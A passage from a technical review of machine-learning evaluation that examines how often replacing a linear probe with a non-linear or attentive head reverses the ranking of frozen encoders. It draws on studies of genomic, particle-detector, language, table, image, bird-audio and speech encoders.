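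On the last task the two orders are unrelated. Ledneva and colleagues attribute this to noise, because the models' scores on that task are so close together. This is plausible, but it would make the linear ranking there as unreliable as the MLP ranking. They describe the other 12 correlations as strongly positive, which overstates the promoter task's correlation of 0.391. With 11 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.62 to differ from zero at the usual 5% level.

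The order changes less often on the average across tasks than on single tasks because much of the variation in gains cancels out. Suppose encoder A leads encoder B by two points on every task under a linear probe. Suppose also that the difference between B's gain and A's gain from an MLP head is normally distributed across tasks, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of three points. B then overtakes A on about 25% of tasks. When the results are averaged over 13 independent tasks, the standard deviation of the difference in gains falls to 3/√13, or 0.83 points, while A's lead under the linear probe is still two points. The chance that B comes out ahead on the average is therefore below 1%.

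Averaging across tasks cancels only the variation that differs between them. If an encoder's features generally suit a non-linear head better than a linear one, the encoder gains on most tasks and the gain remains in the average. HyenaDNA's average gain of 0.052 may be an example.

The correlation of 0.973 is the relevant one for choosing a single model for many genomic tasks, while 0.673 is more relevant for choosing a model to detect methylation in *E. coli*. Ledneva and colleagues also give a correlation of 0.964 over all 143 combinations of model and task, but this is less informative because some tasks are easier than others under either head. That raises the correlation even if the heads disagree about which model is best on each task.

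### When encoders are far apart

*How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the agreement depends on which encoders are being ranked. The study used data from time projection chambers, gas-filled detectors that record the tracks of charged particles in three dimensions. It tested two encoder designs, a ResNet with about 21 million weights and a PointNet with 84,000. Each design had one version with random weights and two trained on simple classification tasks from different experiments.

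Both heads were support-vector machines, which separate classes with the widest possible margin. One was linear, and the other used a radial-basis-function (RBF) kernel, which allows curved boundaries by comparing each new event with stored training events. Six encoders on each of four tasks give 60 pairs of encoders, and switching from the linear head to the RBF head reverses the accuracy order in three of them.

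Every PointNet beat every ResNet on all four tasks under both heads, even though changing the head produced sizeable gains. On a task that involves counting particle tracks, one trained ResNet rose from 69.6% to 78.2% but still scored below the PointNet with random weights, which rose from 80.1% to 83.9%.

Of the 60 pairs, 36 compare a PointNet with a ResNet, and none of these reverses. The other 24 pairs each compare two encoders of the same design, and three of these (12.5%) reverse. In the largest change, one trained ResNet led another by 3.3 points under the linear head and trailed it by 0.4 under the RBF head, although these two were tested on different splits of the data. A ranking that mixes strong and weak designs will look stable even if changing the head often reverses the order of similar encoders.

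Evidence from image encoders is more indirect. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *RankMe*, propose a way to predict an encoder's accuracy without labels. Their measure, also called RankMe, estimates how many dimensions the network's training outputs effectively use:

RankMe = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

where pₖ is the k-th singular value of the matrix of outputs divided by the sum of all singular values. It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and it equals the number of dimensions if the variation is spread evenly. Across 110 ResNet-50 encoders trained with five self-supervised methods, a higher value generally went with higher linear accuracy among encoders trained by the same method.

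Garrido and colleagues then tested whether this would still hold with a non-linear head. A representation that uses few dimensions directly limits a linear probe, so a non-linear head might have helped the SimCLR encoders, whose outputs had low rank, more than the others. The researchers trained a three-layer MLP with 2,048 units per hidden layer on SUN397, a collection of scene photographs. Accuracy rose with RankMe in the same way as before for every method, and a kNN classifier on ImageNet gave similar curves.

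This supports RankMe as a predictor more than the linear ranking. Two scores that each have a correlation of 0.9 with RankMe can have a correlation as low as 0.62 with each other. Garrido and colleagues show the comparison in a graph and do not report how many encoders changed places.

### Language models with nearly equal scores

Several 2026 studies of language models compare linear and MLP heads. Most do so to check whether some kind of information is linearly accessible, which doesn't require ranking the models.

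The most useful study for this purpose is *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, by Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026). They gave mathematics questions to six language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and trained heads on the models' internal vectors. The two tasks were to identify which of 23 misconceptions lay behind a wrong answer and which of 25 mathematical concepts a question required. For each task, the model read either the question alone or the question with one answer option. The non-linear head had one hidden layer of 128 units. Scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the classes.

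| Task | Model reads | Linear scores | Gains | Spearman correlation | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception | question and option | 0.330 to 0.389 | −0.024 to +0.012 | 0.71 | 3 of 15 |
| Misconception | question only | 0.308 to 0.351 | −0.022 to −0.005 | 0.81 | 2 of 15 |
| Concept | question and option | 0.729 to 0.763 | +0.019 to +0.032 | 0.95 | 0 of 15 |
| Concept | question only | 0.771 to 0.797 | +0.007 to +0.029 | 0.49 | 5 of 15 |

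On the concept task, the MLP head raised scores more on average when the model read the question with an option than when it read only the question. No pair of models changed order in the first setting, though three models tied. The gains there differed by at most 0.013, while the linear scores differed by up to 0.034. When the model read only the question, the gains differed by up to 0.022 and the linear scores by up to 0.026. Gemma-2-9B, the strongest model under the linear probe, gained the least and dropped from first place to fourth, while Qwen2.5-3B, the weakest, gained the most.

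On the misconception task, the MLP head usually did worse than the linear probe. Although an MLP with enough hidden units can copy any linear probe, a trained one can still do worse because it has to learn from limited data. Kavuri and colleagues had only 565 labelled examples of misconceptions and trained the MLP for a fixed 20 epochs without early stopping. They point out that a head with more capacity may overfit on so few examples. On the concept task, which had 15,384 examples, the MLP head beat the linear probe in all 12 comparisons.

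These reversals are weak evidence that the head matters. When Kavuri and colleagues trained and tested on different fifths of the data, linear scores had a standard deviation of up to 0.09 for misconceptions and 0.053 for concepts, more than most of the differences between models, so they avoid ranking models on small differences. They also report each head's best layer, so the two heads' scores for the same model may come from different layers. The safest conclusion is that neither head's scores can reliably rank six models that score this closely.

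*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests whether heads on four language models can detect truthfulness in medical statements. It reports scores averaged across the models, so readers can't count how often two models change places. An MLP head with 128 units raised the mean AUROC from 0.741 to 0.763, but the gain was large enough to separate the confidence intervals in only one of 16 combinations of model and writing style. Readers can still rank the four writing styles by their average scores, and one pair changes places. With the linear probe, statements written as notes scored lowest, at 0.704 against 0.723 for colloquial statements. With the MLP head, notes scored 0.743 and colloquial statements 0.738.

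*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) tests whether language models and vision-language models encode directions and angles. In preliminary experiments, MLP heads raised accuracy on both kinds of model and left the conclusions unchanged. Those conclusions are about what the models encode, so they could hold even if the order of the models changed. The study gives no MLP scores, so the order can't be checked.

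### Layers of a single encoder

Researchers also use probes to rank the layers of one network, and changing the head can affect this ranking too. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, studied the text encoder of CLIP, an image-and-text model. They trained heads to recognise a colour or a spatial relation in a caption, then changed the word for it (for example, "on" to "beneath"). The score is the share of edited captions for which the head predicted the new label, minus the share expected by chance.

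For spatial relations, the second layer scored 0.045 under a linear probe, seventh among the eight layers Garg and Shani list. Under an MLP head with two hidden layers, it scored 0.214 and came first. Seven of the 28 pairs of layers changed order, six of them because of this layer. For colour, three pairs changed order and the last two layers remained the top two. The layer where spatial information is most accessible therefore depends on the head. In the last layer, however, the spatial score stayed low under both heads (0.066 and 0.086), which supports Garg and Shani's main finding that the encoder loses most of this information by the end.

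They also compared CLIP with a much simpler representation, a list of how often each word occurs. On colour, word counts scored higher than CLIP's last layer under the linear probe (0.359 to 0.292) but lower under the MLP head (0.259 to 0.319). Switching to the MLP head lowered the word-count score by 0.100 and raised CLIP's by 0.027, so the reversal comes more from the MLP's failure on word counts than from information in CLIP that the linear probe missed.

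The comparison also uses only one of five data splits, the one least favourable to CLIP on colour. Averaged over all five, the linear scores were 0.332 for word counts and 0.312 for CLIP, so word counts originally led by less than the single split suggests.

### Tables and the problem of comparing two vectors

The largest reversals occur among encoders for tables of data. In *TRL-Bench*, Pang, Jian and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models that turn rows, columns or whole tables into vectors. They trained a linear head and an MLP head with 256 hidden units on each supervised task.

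One of their tasks is record linkage, in which the head must decide whether two rows from different tables, such as two shops' product lists, describe the same thing. Pang and colleagues tested 14 encoders on 16 datasets and measured F1 for the matching pairs of rows. When F1 is averaged over all the datasets, replacing the linear head with an MLP changes the order of 19 of the 91 pairs of encoders. On the four datasets from WDC, a collection of product offers, 25 pairs change order. The table below shows seven of the 14 encoders on WDC. The cosine column uses no trained head and counts two rows as a match if the angle between their vectors is small enough.

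| Encoder | Linear probe | MLP head | Cosine | Rank, linear → MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.093 | 0.379 | 0.390 | 1 → 3 |
| TABBIE | 0.092 | 0.188 | 0.389 | 2 → 7 |
| TUTA | 0.090 | 0.365 | 0.354 | 3 → 4 |
| GTE | 0.072 | 0.550 | 0.511 | 4 → 2 |
| TabICL | 0.048 | 0.245 | 0.341 | 7 → 5 |
| TransTab | 0.041 | 0.760 | 0.567 | 8= → 1 |
| SAINT | 0.032 | 0.235 | 0.429 | 11 → 6 |

TransTab rises from joint eighth place to first, with twice BERT's score. Most encoders' MLP scores on record linkage varied by about 0.01 across five random seeds, so random variation in training the heads cannot explain a change this large.

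The linear probe does badly because of how the two vectors reach it. Pang and colleagues place them end to end, so for rows a and b the linear head computes

s(a, b) = w·a + v·b + c

This adds a score for one row to a score for the other and never compares them. Take two products, each listed in both shops, with rows a₁ and a₂ in the first table and b₁ and b₂ in the second. Whatever the weights,

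s(a₁, b₁) + s(a₂, b₂) = s(a₁, b₂) + s(a₂, b₁).

This is the two-sign problem from the previous section with vectors in place of signs, so a linear head can't accept both true matches and reject both false ones. It can learn only which rows are more likely to have a match at all. An MLP head can combine features of both rows, and cosine similarity multiplies them directly. On WDC, cosine similarity averaged 0.415 across the 14 encoders, and the linear probe averaged 0.049. Cosine similarity and the MLP head both rank TransTab first and GTE second.

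TransTab's lead over GTE is still doubtful. Many rows in the WDC test pairs also occur in training pairs, in other combinations, so a flexible head may have learned to recognise particular rows. Pang and colleagues repeated the test using only pairs in which both rows were new. On the largest WDC dataset, TransTab's score, averaged over the two heads, fell from 0.401 to 0.190, while GTE's fell only from 0.311 to 0.309. GTE scored higher than TransTab on all four WDC datasets. The linear probe ranked these encoders badly, but the order that replaced its ranking was partly due to the head recognising rows from training.

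Two other tasks also involve pairs, but of whole tables. Pang and colleagues tried several ways of pooling each of these tables into one vector. For both heads, the counts here use the pooling method that works best with the MLP head.

In the table subset task, 27 of 45 pairs of encoders change order when an MLP head replaces the linear one, and the correlation between the two rankings is −0.22. However, the linear ranking is not very informative, because the ten encoders scored only between 0.379 and 0.443 with a linear head, and always choosing the most common class would score 0.369. With the MLP head they scored between 0.472 and 0.718, so the more expressive head is clearly the better test here.

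The result for union classification, which asks whether two tables could be stacked into one, is harder to dismiss. Linear scores ranged from 0.686 to 0.757, far above the baseline of 0.331, so the linear probe was finding information relevant to the task. Nine of the 45 pairs of encoders still changed order. The encoder TURL came last under the linear head, at 0.686, and fifth under the MLP head, at 0.942. It passed TaBERT, which scored 0.702 under the linear head and 0.818 under the MLP head. The spread over random seeds for these MLP scores was below 0.01.

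The MLP head helped less on tasks on single rows or columns. In two tasks on columns, its average gain was between zero and two points. For predicting a missing value from the rest of a row, Pang and colleagues report that the main ranking is consistent under both heads, but encoders with similar scores can still change places. When the value was a number, the linear head put SCARF first with an error of 0.592, TabBinning second with 0.593 and DAE third with 0.598. The MLP head reversed that order, with errors of 0.536 for DAE, 0.545 for TabBinning and 0.546 for SCARF. Pang and colleagues chose these three as encoders that benefit from an MLP, so these results are weak evidence of how common such reversals are.

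### Results for all the comparisons

The counts in this table come from the published scores, and ties do not count as reversals. With six models there are only 15 pairs, so a single reversal changes the share of reversed pairs by about seven percentage points.

| Study and task | What the heads rank | Non-linear head | Spearman correlation | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledneva and colleagues, average of 13 tasks | 11 genomic models | MLP, 256 units | 0.97 | 3 of 55 (5%) |
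| Ledneva and colleagues, single tasks | 11 genomic models | MLP, 256 units | −0.08 to 0.98 | no scores published |
| Wheeler and colleagues, four tasks | 6 detector encoders | RBF support-vector machine | 0.94 to 1 | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Kavuri and colleagues, misconceptions, two settings | 6 language models | MLP, 128 units | 0.71 and 0.81 | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| Kavuri and colleagues, concepts, two settings | 6 language models | MLP, 128 units | 0.95 and 0.49 | 5 of 30 (17%) |
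| Pang and colleagues, record linkage, all datasets | 14 table encoders | MLP, 256 units | 0.80 | 19 of 91 (21%) |
| Pang and colleagues, record linkage, WDC only | 14 table encoders | MLP, 256 units | 0.60 | 25 of 91 (27%) |
| Pang and colleagues, union classification | 10 table encoders | MLP, 256 units | 0.68 | 9 of 45 (20%) |
| Pang and colleagues, table subset | 10 table encoders | MLP, 256 units | −0.22 | 27 of 45 (60%) |
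| Garg and Shani, colour | 8 layers of one encoder | MLP, 256 and 128 units | 0.90 | 3 of 28 (11%) |
| Garg and Shani, spatial relations | 8 layers of one encoder | MLP, 256 and 128 units | 0.48 | 7 of 28 (25%) |

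## Heads that read patches or frames instead of their average

In most comparisons so far, both heads read the same single vector. But a vision transformer produces a vector for every patch, and many speech encoders produce one for every 20 milliseconds of sound. A head that reads all of these vectors can use information that pooling discards, and switching to one often raises scores far more than adding a hidden layer.

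### What an average leaves out

Suppose an image has only two patches, the encoder represents each patch by two signs (u, v), and the label depends on whether the signs match within each patch. In one image the patches are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the signs match in both patches. In another the patches are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the signs match in neither. The patches average to (0, 0) in both images, so any head that reads only the average receives the same input for both and can't distinguish them. This includes the MLP head that solved the two-sign problem earlier.

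Averaging can also weaken a signal without erasing it. Suppose a bird fills 10 of 196 patches and raises some feature by *s* there, while the feature also varies at random from patch to patch with standard deviation σ. In the average over all patches, the signal is 10*s*/196, or 0.05*s*, and the noise has standard deviation σ/√196, or 0.07σ, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.7*s*/σ. Averaging only the bird's patches would give a ratio of 3.2*s*/σ, which is 4.4 times as high. In general, averaging only the *k* relevant patches out of *N* improves the ratio by a factor of √(*N*/*k*).

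The class token can avoid this problem because it collects information inside the encoder, where it can draw on some patches more than others. Whether it does so depends on pretraining. DINO and other joint-embedding encoders represent each altered copy of an image as one vector and learn by comparing these vectors, so their training directly shapes a summary of the whole image. In masked image modelling, the network sees some patches and predicts the others. MAE (masked autoencoder) hides about 75% of the patches and predicts their pixels. This task rewards patch vectors that help predict the missing pixels, but doesn't require any single vector to describe the whole image.

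Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, present a masked encoder called Bootleg and define four probes for comparing it with others:

- Patch is a linear probe on the average of the patch vectors.
- CLS is a linear probe on the class token.
- X-Attn uses attention to pool all the vectors, then applies a linear layer.
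- X-Blk adds an MLP between the attention and the linear layer.

The table shows ImageNet accuracy for seven ViT-B encoders (the base size of vision transformer, between the small ViT-S and the large ViT-L). Each score is the best from 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The main results cover Patch, CLS and X-Blk.

| Encoder | Pretraining | Patch (%) | CLS (%) | X-Blk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
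| DINO | joint embedding | 71.4 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| MoCo v3 | joint embedding | 71.7 | 76.2 | 77.3 |
| MAE | masked | 66.1 | 67.2 | 76.0 |
| CrossMAE | masked | 65.5 | 64.8 | 75.6 |
| data2vec 2.0 | masked | 62.2 | 61.0 | 73.7 |
| I-JEPA | masked | 67.0 | no class token | 72.4 |
| Bootleg | masked | 75.5 | 76.7 | 79.2 |

Both kinds of encoder score lower with the patch average than with X-Blk, DINO by 6.3 points and MAE by 9.9. Using the class token instead of the average brings DINO to within 0.2 points of its X-Blk score, but raises MAE's score by only 1.1 points.

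Models trained with masking don't always lose many points to averaging. I-JEPA predicts vectors produced by a slowly updated copy of itself instead of pixels, and Bootleg predicts vectors from several layers of such a copy. They lose 5.4 and 3.7 points, less than DINO. But data2vec 2.0 also predicts the vectors of a copy and loses 11.5 points, so the choice of target can't fully explain the differences.

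*Beyond [cls]* (2024) traces the weakness to attention inside masked encoders, where the class token fails to collect information properly from the relevant patches. MAE's patches also attend less widely than those of joint-embedding encoders, which suggests that MAE's patches describe local fragments of the image.

Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, calculated the directions in which patch vectors vary most. In every encoder trained with masking, some of the strongest directions mainly encoded a patch's position (left or right, top or bottom) and responded in much the same way to photographs and synthetic noise. DINO and a supervised transformer did not show this pattern. Shrinking these directions improved kNN classification.

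However, this positional signal can't directly explain the low linear scores. A component that depends only on position adds the same constant to every image's average, and a linear probe can cancel a constant. Shrinking a direction is also an affine change, so it doesn't affect the best linear score.

### How an attentive probe works

*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares many versions of the attentive probe and proposes a compact one called efficient probing (EP). EP works as follows for patch vectors x₁ to x_N with D features each.

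1. Take M learned vectors u₁ to u_M, called queries, and compute the dot product of each query with each patch: s_ji = u_j · x_i.
2. For each query, turn the N results into weights that sum to one: a_ji = exp(s_ji) / Σₖ exp(s_jk).
3. Use the weights to average the patches, and multiply the result by a learned matrix with D/M rows: y_j = V_j Σᵢ a_ji x_i.
4. Join y₁ to y_M into one vector y and apply a linear classifier: p = softmax(W y + b).

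Training adjusts the queries, the matrices V_j and the classifier together, while the encoder stays frozen.

If all the queries are zero, every patch has weight 1/N and the probe reads the ordinary average, so it can do anything a linear probe on the average can do. If the probe reads only one vector, that vector's weight is always 1 and the probe is linear. With several vectors the probe is non-linear, even without a hidden layer, because the weights depend on the patches.

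This lets a linear classifier tell apart the two images in the two-patch example. With the query (1, 1), the patches (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have dot products of 2 and −2, which give weights of 0.98 and 0.02 and a pooled vector of about (0.96, 0.96). The patches (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both have a dot product of 0, so they receive equal weights and the pooled vector is (0, 0).

The probe still does not use the order of the patches, so it can use location only if the patch vectors contain it. The positional signal in masked encoders, which is noise for naming objects, may be useful for the structured tasks in the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, which include counting objects and judging their orientation. On these tasks, Lowe and colleagues' ViT-S version of MAE scored 39.1% with the patch average, 38.9% with the class token and 53.2% with X-Blk. DINO scored 38.1%, 35.5% and 51.3% respectively.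 DINO's class token does not help, presumably because comparing random crops trains it to discard location.

Most attentive probes first multiply each patch by another learned matrix, called the key matrix. EP leaves it out because (Kx) · q equals x · (Kᵀq), so a learned query can have the same effect without it. With 12 queries each, EP and a standard version with a key matrix both reached 75.1% on MAE, but EP used 1.36 million trainable parameters and the standard version used 1.95 million.

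### Better pooling or a non-linear head

An attentive probe changes both the pooling and the shape of the head, so its gain could come from either. *Attention, Please!* ablates the head's components on a ViT-B version of MAE. The value matrix in the table consists of V₁ to V_M.

| Head | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Average, linear classifier | 66.7 |
| Average, value matrix, linear classifier | 68.0 |
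| One query, no value matrix | 71.7 |
| One query with a three-layer MLP to set the weights | 72.8 |
| 12 queries, no value matrix | 72.1 |
| 12 queries, value matrix | 75.1 |

A single query adds only 768 numbers to the head and raises accuracy by 5 points. Setting the patch weights with an MLP instead adds about one more point. Most of the improvement from one query therefore comes from a simple choice of which patches to read.

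The value matrix adds 3 points because it lets each of the 12 queries draw on all 768 features instead of only its own 64. On a plain average, it can't expand the set of rules the classifier can express, because two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one. The rise from 66.7% to 68.0% in that case must therefore come from how the training went.

The gain does not come from the size of the head either. A version with 48 queries and a shorter output vector scored 70.3%, compared with 67.7% for the linear probe on the class token, even though it has slightly more than 200,000 trainable parameters, about a quarter as many as the probe. The queries also seem to help by finding the object. Replacing one query's weights with equal ones reduced accuracy most when that query had concentrated on the area inside the labelled box around the object.

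Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) include the missing comparison, an MLP on the average, in *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?*, which tests encoders on bird recordings. They pretrained masked encoders called Bird-MAE on bird sounds and compared them with Audio-MAE, a masked encoder for general audio. The encoders read spectrograms, images of sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. A bird call typically fills a small part of the spectrogram, so averaging can dilute it heavily.

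They also propose a prototypical probe. For each species *c*, it learns 20 vectors p_cj, called prototypes, and looks for the patch that is most similar to each one:

s_cj = maxᵢ cos(p_cj, x_i)

The score for the species is a weighted sum of these similarities plus a constant, and no weight can be negative. One closely matching patch can therefore raise the score, even if many other patches contain only wind. The table gives mean average precision, which measures how well a head ranks recordings that contain a species above those that don't.

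| Encoder | Linear (%) | MLP (%) | Attentive (%) | Prototypical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-MAE, ViT-B | 9.4 | 10.5 | 31.4 | 20.9 |
| Bird-MAE, ViT-B | 13.1 | 17.2 | 43.1 | 43.8 |
| Bird-MAE, ViT-L | 13.3 | 15.2 | 47.8 | 50.0 |
| Bird-MAE, ViT-H | 13.8 | 18.7 | 45.7 | 47.5 |

Adding a hidden layer on top of the average raises scores by 1 to 5 points, while reading the patches with an attentive probe raises them by 22 to 35 points. On the ViT-L encoder, the prototypical probe has fewer trainable parameters than the MLP (430,000 versus 535,000) and scores more than three times as high. Most of the useful information is in the patches but is hard to recover from their average.

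### Rankings of image encoders

Such large gains often don't overturn a ranking. *Attention, Please!* scored 19 encoders on ImageNet with a linear probe and with 32-query EP.

| Encoder | Linear (%) | EP (%) | Gain | Rank, linear → EP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, ViT-L | 86.6 | 87.1 | +0.5 | 1 → 1 |
| SigLIP2, ViT-L | 85.2 | 87.0 | +1.8 | 2= → 2 |
| DINOv2, ViT-L | 85.2 | 85.6 | +0.4 | 2= → 5 |
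| AIMv2, ViT-L | 84.8 | 85.9 | +1.1 | 4 → 4 |
| SigLIP, ViT-L | 84.1 | 86.1 | +2.0 | 5 → 3 |
| DINOv3, ViT-B | 84.0 | 84.4 | +0.4 | 6 → 6 |
| Franca, ViT-L | 83.8 | 84.3 | +0.5 | 7 → 7 |
| DINOv2, ViT-B | 83.2 | 84.0 | +0.8 | 8 → 8 |
| CLIP, ViT-L | 82.3 | 83.4 | +1.1 | 9 → 10 |
| CAPI, ViT-L | 81.5 | 83.6 | +2.1 | 10 → 9 |
| BEiTv2, ViT-B | 79.0 | 81.7 | +2.7 | 11 → 11 |
| iBOT, ViT-B | 78.7 | 79.2 | +0.5 | 12 → 13 |
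| DINO, ViT-B | 77.3 | 77.8 | +0.5 | 13 → 14 |
| MAE, ViT-L | 76.0 | 79.3 | +3.3 | 14 → 12 |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 74.3 | 75.1 | +0.8 | 15 → 16 |
| MAE, ViT-B | 67.7 | 75.6 | +7.9 | 16 → 15 |
| SimMIM, ViT-B | 51.5 | 65.1 | +13.6 | 17 → 17 |
| MAE, ViT-S | 47.4 | 64.6 | +17.2 | 18 → 18 |
| DiT, ViT-XL | 32.7 | 57.0 | +24.3 | 19 → 19 |

Of the 170 pairs without a tie, only 7 (4%) reverse, and the Spearman correlation is 0.98. The encoders that were furthest behind gained the most. DiT, an image generator, gained 24.3 points but stayed last, because it had trailed the next encoder up, the ViT-S version of MAE, by 14.7 points and gained only 7.1 more.

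The encoders that did change places had closer scores to begin with. The ViT-B version of MAE had trailed BYOL, a joint-embedding encoder, by 6.6 points, but it gained 7.1 points more than BYOL and passed it. CAPI, a masked encoder, passed CLIP. *Attention, Please!* concludes that such changes challenge the view that masked encoders are weaker. The evidence is mixed, because MAE and BYOL also differ in architecture, and the version of MAE that passed DINO and iBOT is larger than either. The five ViT-B encoders in the table that were pretrained on ImageNet alone (BEiTv2, iBOT, DINO, MAE and SimMIM) rank in the same order under both heads.

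The results from Lowe and colleagues allow comparisons between encoders of the same size. The counts below compare the better of their two linear probes with X-Blk, on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs labelled by species. The counts exclude ties and models with smaller patches.

| Size | Encoders | Reversed pairs, ImageNet | Reversed pairs, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
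| ViT-S | 8 | 4 of 28 | 4 of 28 |
| ViT-B | 9 | 3 of 33 | 8 of 36 |
| ViT-L | 7 | 4 of 21 | 3 of 20 |
| Total | 24 | 11 of 82 (13%) | 15 of 84 (18%) |

The largest reversal is on iNaturalist, where the ViT-B version of DINO leads MAE by 63.7% to 43.3% with a linear probe, but MAE leads by 70.7% to 70.1% with X-Blk. This may be because telling species apart depends on small details, which a summary of the whole image may leave out.

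I-JEPA is involved in 5 of the 11 reversals on ImageNet. At the smallest size, it leads MAE, CrossMAE and data2vec 2.0 under the linear probe and trails all three under X-Blk. Lowe and colleagues had to train their own I-JEPA encoders at these sizes, and the ViT-B and ViT-L versions scored at least 3 points below published results. They also pretrained the ViT-S encoders on a shorter schedule with three random seeds. In those runs, I-JEPA averaged 51.5% to MAE's 43.2% with the Patch probe, and 62.1% to MAE's 64.5% with X-Blk. The reversal is likely but not certain, because I-JEPA's X-Blk scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

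Changing which single vector a linear probe reads can reorder encoders about as often. Among the encoders with a class token, switching from the patch average to the class token reverses 9 of 64 pairs (14%) on ImageNet. The ViT-S version of Bootleg ranks first with the average and fourth with the class token. A linear ranking of vision transformers is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which vector the probe read. In the table of 19 encoders, the linear probe reads the average for SigLIP, SigLIP2, DiT and AIMv2, and the class token for the other transformers.

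### Rankings of audio encoders

Order changes more often in the audio results. Rauch and colleagues compared six encoders on bird recordings from eight places, and switching from a linear to a prototypical probe reverses 46 of 120 pairs (38%). On the High Sierra recordings, which they also used to tune their settings, 10 of 15 pairs reverse. (Another of their tables gives slightly different linear scores for some of the same encoders, and with those it is 9 of 15.)

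A SimCLR encoder accounts for 30 of the 46 reversals. It leads the linear ranking on five of the eight tasks but comes last under the prototypical probe on all eight, and its own score falls on six. It is the only one of the six encoders that learned by comparing whole clips instead of filling in hidden parts, which fits the pattern in images. But it also has a different architecture, so the cause is uncertain. The linear ranking was not very informative in any case. On recordings from Sapsucker Woods, for example, linear scores ranged from 2.5% to 7.0%, while the best prototypical score was 37.7%.

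*Unmute the Patch Tokens* (2025) reports scores for six general-audio encoders with linear, MLP and attentive heads. The linear and MLP heads read a single vector, and the attentive head reads the patches.

| Encoder | Linear | MLP | Attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEATs | 24.7 | 26.3 | 21.9 |
| Dasheng | 21.0 | 21.1 | 27.5 |
| ASiT | 18.4 | 19.2 | 18.7 |
| EAT | 17.3 | 20.6 | 26.1 |
| SSLAM | 17.0 | 20.0 | 24.5 |
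| Audio-MAE | 8.4 | 8.8 | 17.1 |

Replacing the linear head with an MLP reverses the order of 2 of the 15 encoder pairs, and replacing it with the attentive head reverses 5. With the attentive head, which reads the patches, BEATs drops from first place to fourth because its score falls by 2.9 points while those of three other encoders rise by at least 6.5.

### Speech: nine encoders and two sets of heads

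In speech, averaging the frames also discards their order. *Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking* (Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues, 2023) tested whether averaging and other features of the head affected the rankings in SUPERB, then the main benchmark for speech encoders. The paper scored nine encoders on seven tasks with two sets of heads.

For two of the tasks, Zaiem and colleagues first used a linear probe on averaged frames, as in SUPERB, and then replaced it with a different head. In emotion recognition, the head sorts 10,039 utterances by ten speakers into neutral, happy, sad and angry. The new head was ECAPA-TDNN, a network that uses attention to combine patterns over time. In intent classification, the head sorts requests to a home assistant into 18 scenarios, such as "calendar" and "alarm". The new head was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sequence of frames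 in both directions.

| Encoder | Emotion, linear (%) | Emotion, ECAPA-TDNN (%) | Intent, linear (%) | Intent, BiLSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM Large | 75.3 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 85.8 |
| HuBERT Large | 71.3 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 80.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 69.3 | 68.4 | 66.0 | 79.0 |
| HuBERT Base | 67.5 | 78.2 | 53.8 | 79.4 |
| WavLM Base+ | 67.1 | 72.6 | 57.9 | 81.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 66.4 | 73.2 | 59.0 | 77.7 |
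| DistilHuBERT | 65.0 | 72.4 | 46.6 | 74.9 |
| data2vec Large | 64.1 | 71.3 | 69.8 | 79.9 |
| data2vec Base | 63.0 | 72.0 | 56.9 | 73.4 |

In emotion recognition, 14 of the 36 encoder pairs (39%) reverse order. HuBERT Base rises from fourth place to first, and wav2vec 2.0 Large falls from third to last. In intent classification, 8 pairs (22%) reverse and WavLM Large stays first. Some of the emotion reversals are fragile because six of the nine encoders score between 71.3% and 73.2% with ECAPA-TDNN, and 6 of the 14 reversals are between these six.

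For emotion recognition, Zaiem and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.34 and a Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks, of 0.22. Their published scores give 0.22 for Spearman and 0.34 for Pearson, so the two numbers seem to have swapped columns. The two emotion rankings therefore agree even less than the reported Spearman correlation suggests. *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues, 2023), the longer version of the study, reports the same figures.

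On LibriSpeech, a standard collection of recorded audiobooks for speech recognition, the correlation was 0.97. This result isn't evidence about linear probes, because both heads were large non-linear networks that read every frame. Zaiem and colleagues suspect that the encoders are overfitted to LibriSpeech, which is often part of their pretraining data. The encoders' word error rates also varied widely, from 3.1% to 14.0% under SUPERB's head, and that alone makes their order more stable.

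On other speech recognition tasks, two non-linear heads could produce very different rankings. The correlation between their results was 0.56 for spontaneous English conversation and 0.15 for Basque. For Basque, a simpler network that labelled each frame separately replaced SUPERB's BiLSTM and made many more errors.

### Which layers the head reads

The larger heads in these experiments also changed which layers of the encoder contributed to the result. Zaiem and colleagues did not use only the last layer. As in SUPERB, the head received a weighted sum of all the layers,

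R = Σᵢ wᵢ Rᵢ

where Rᵢ holds the frame vectors from layer *i*, and training set the weights wᵢ together with the head. In emotion recognition, the linear probe relied on a single late layer, while ECAPA-TDNN spread its weights and often used early layers. Zaiem and colleagues suggest that the linear probe may mostly use the words, and the larger head the sound of the voice.

To separate the two effects, Zaiem and colleagues retrained each head on four encoders, with the layer weights fixed at the values learned with either the linear probe or ECAPA-TDNN.

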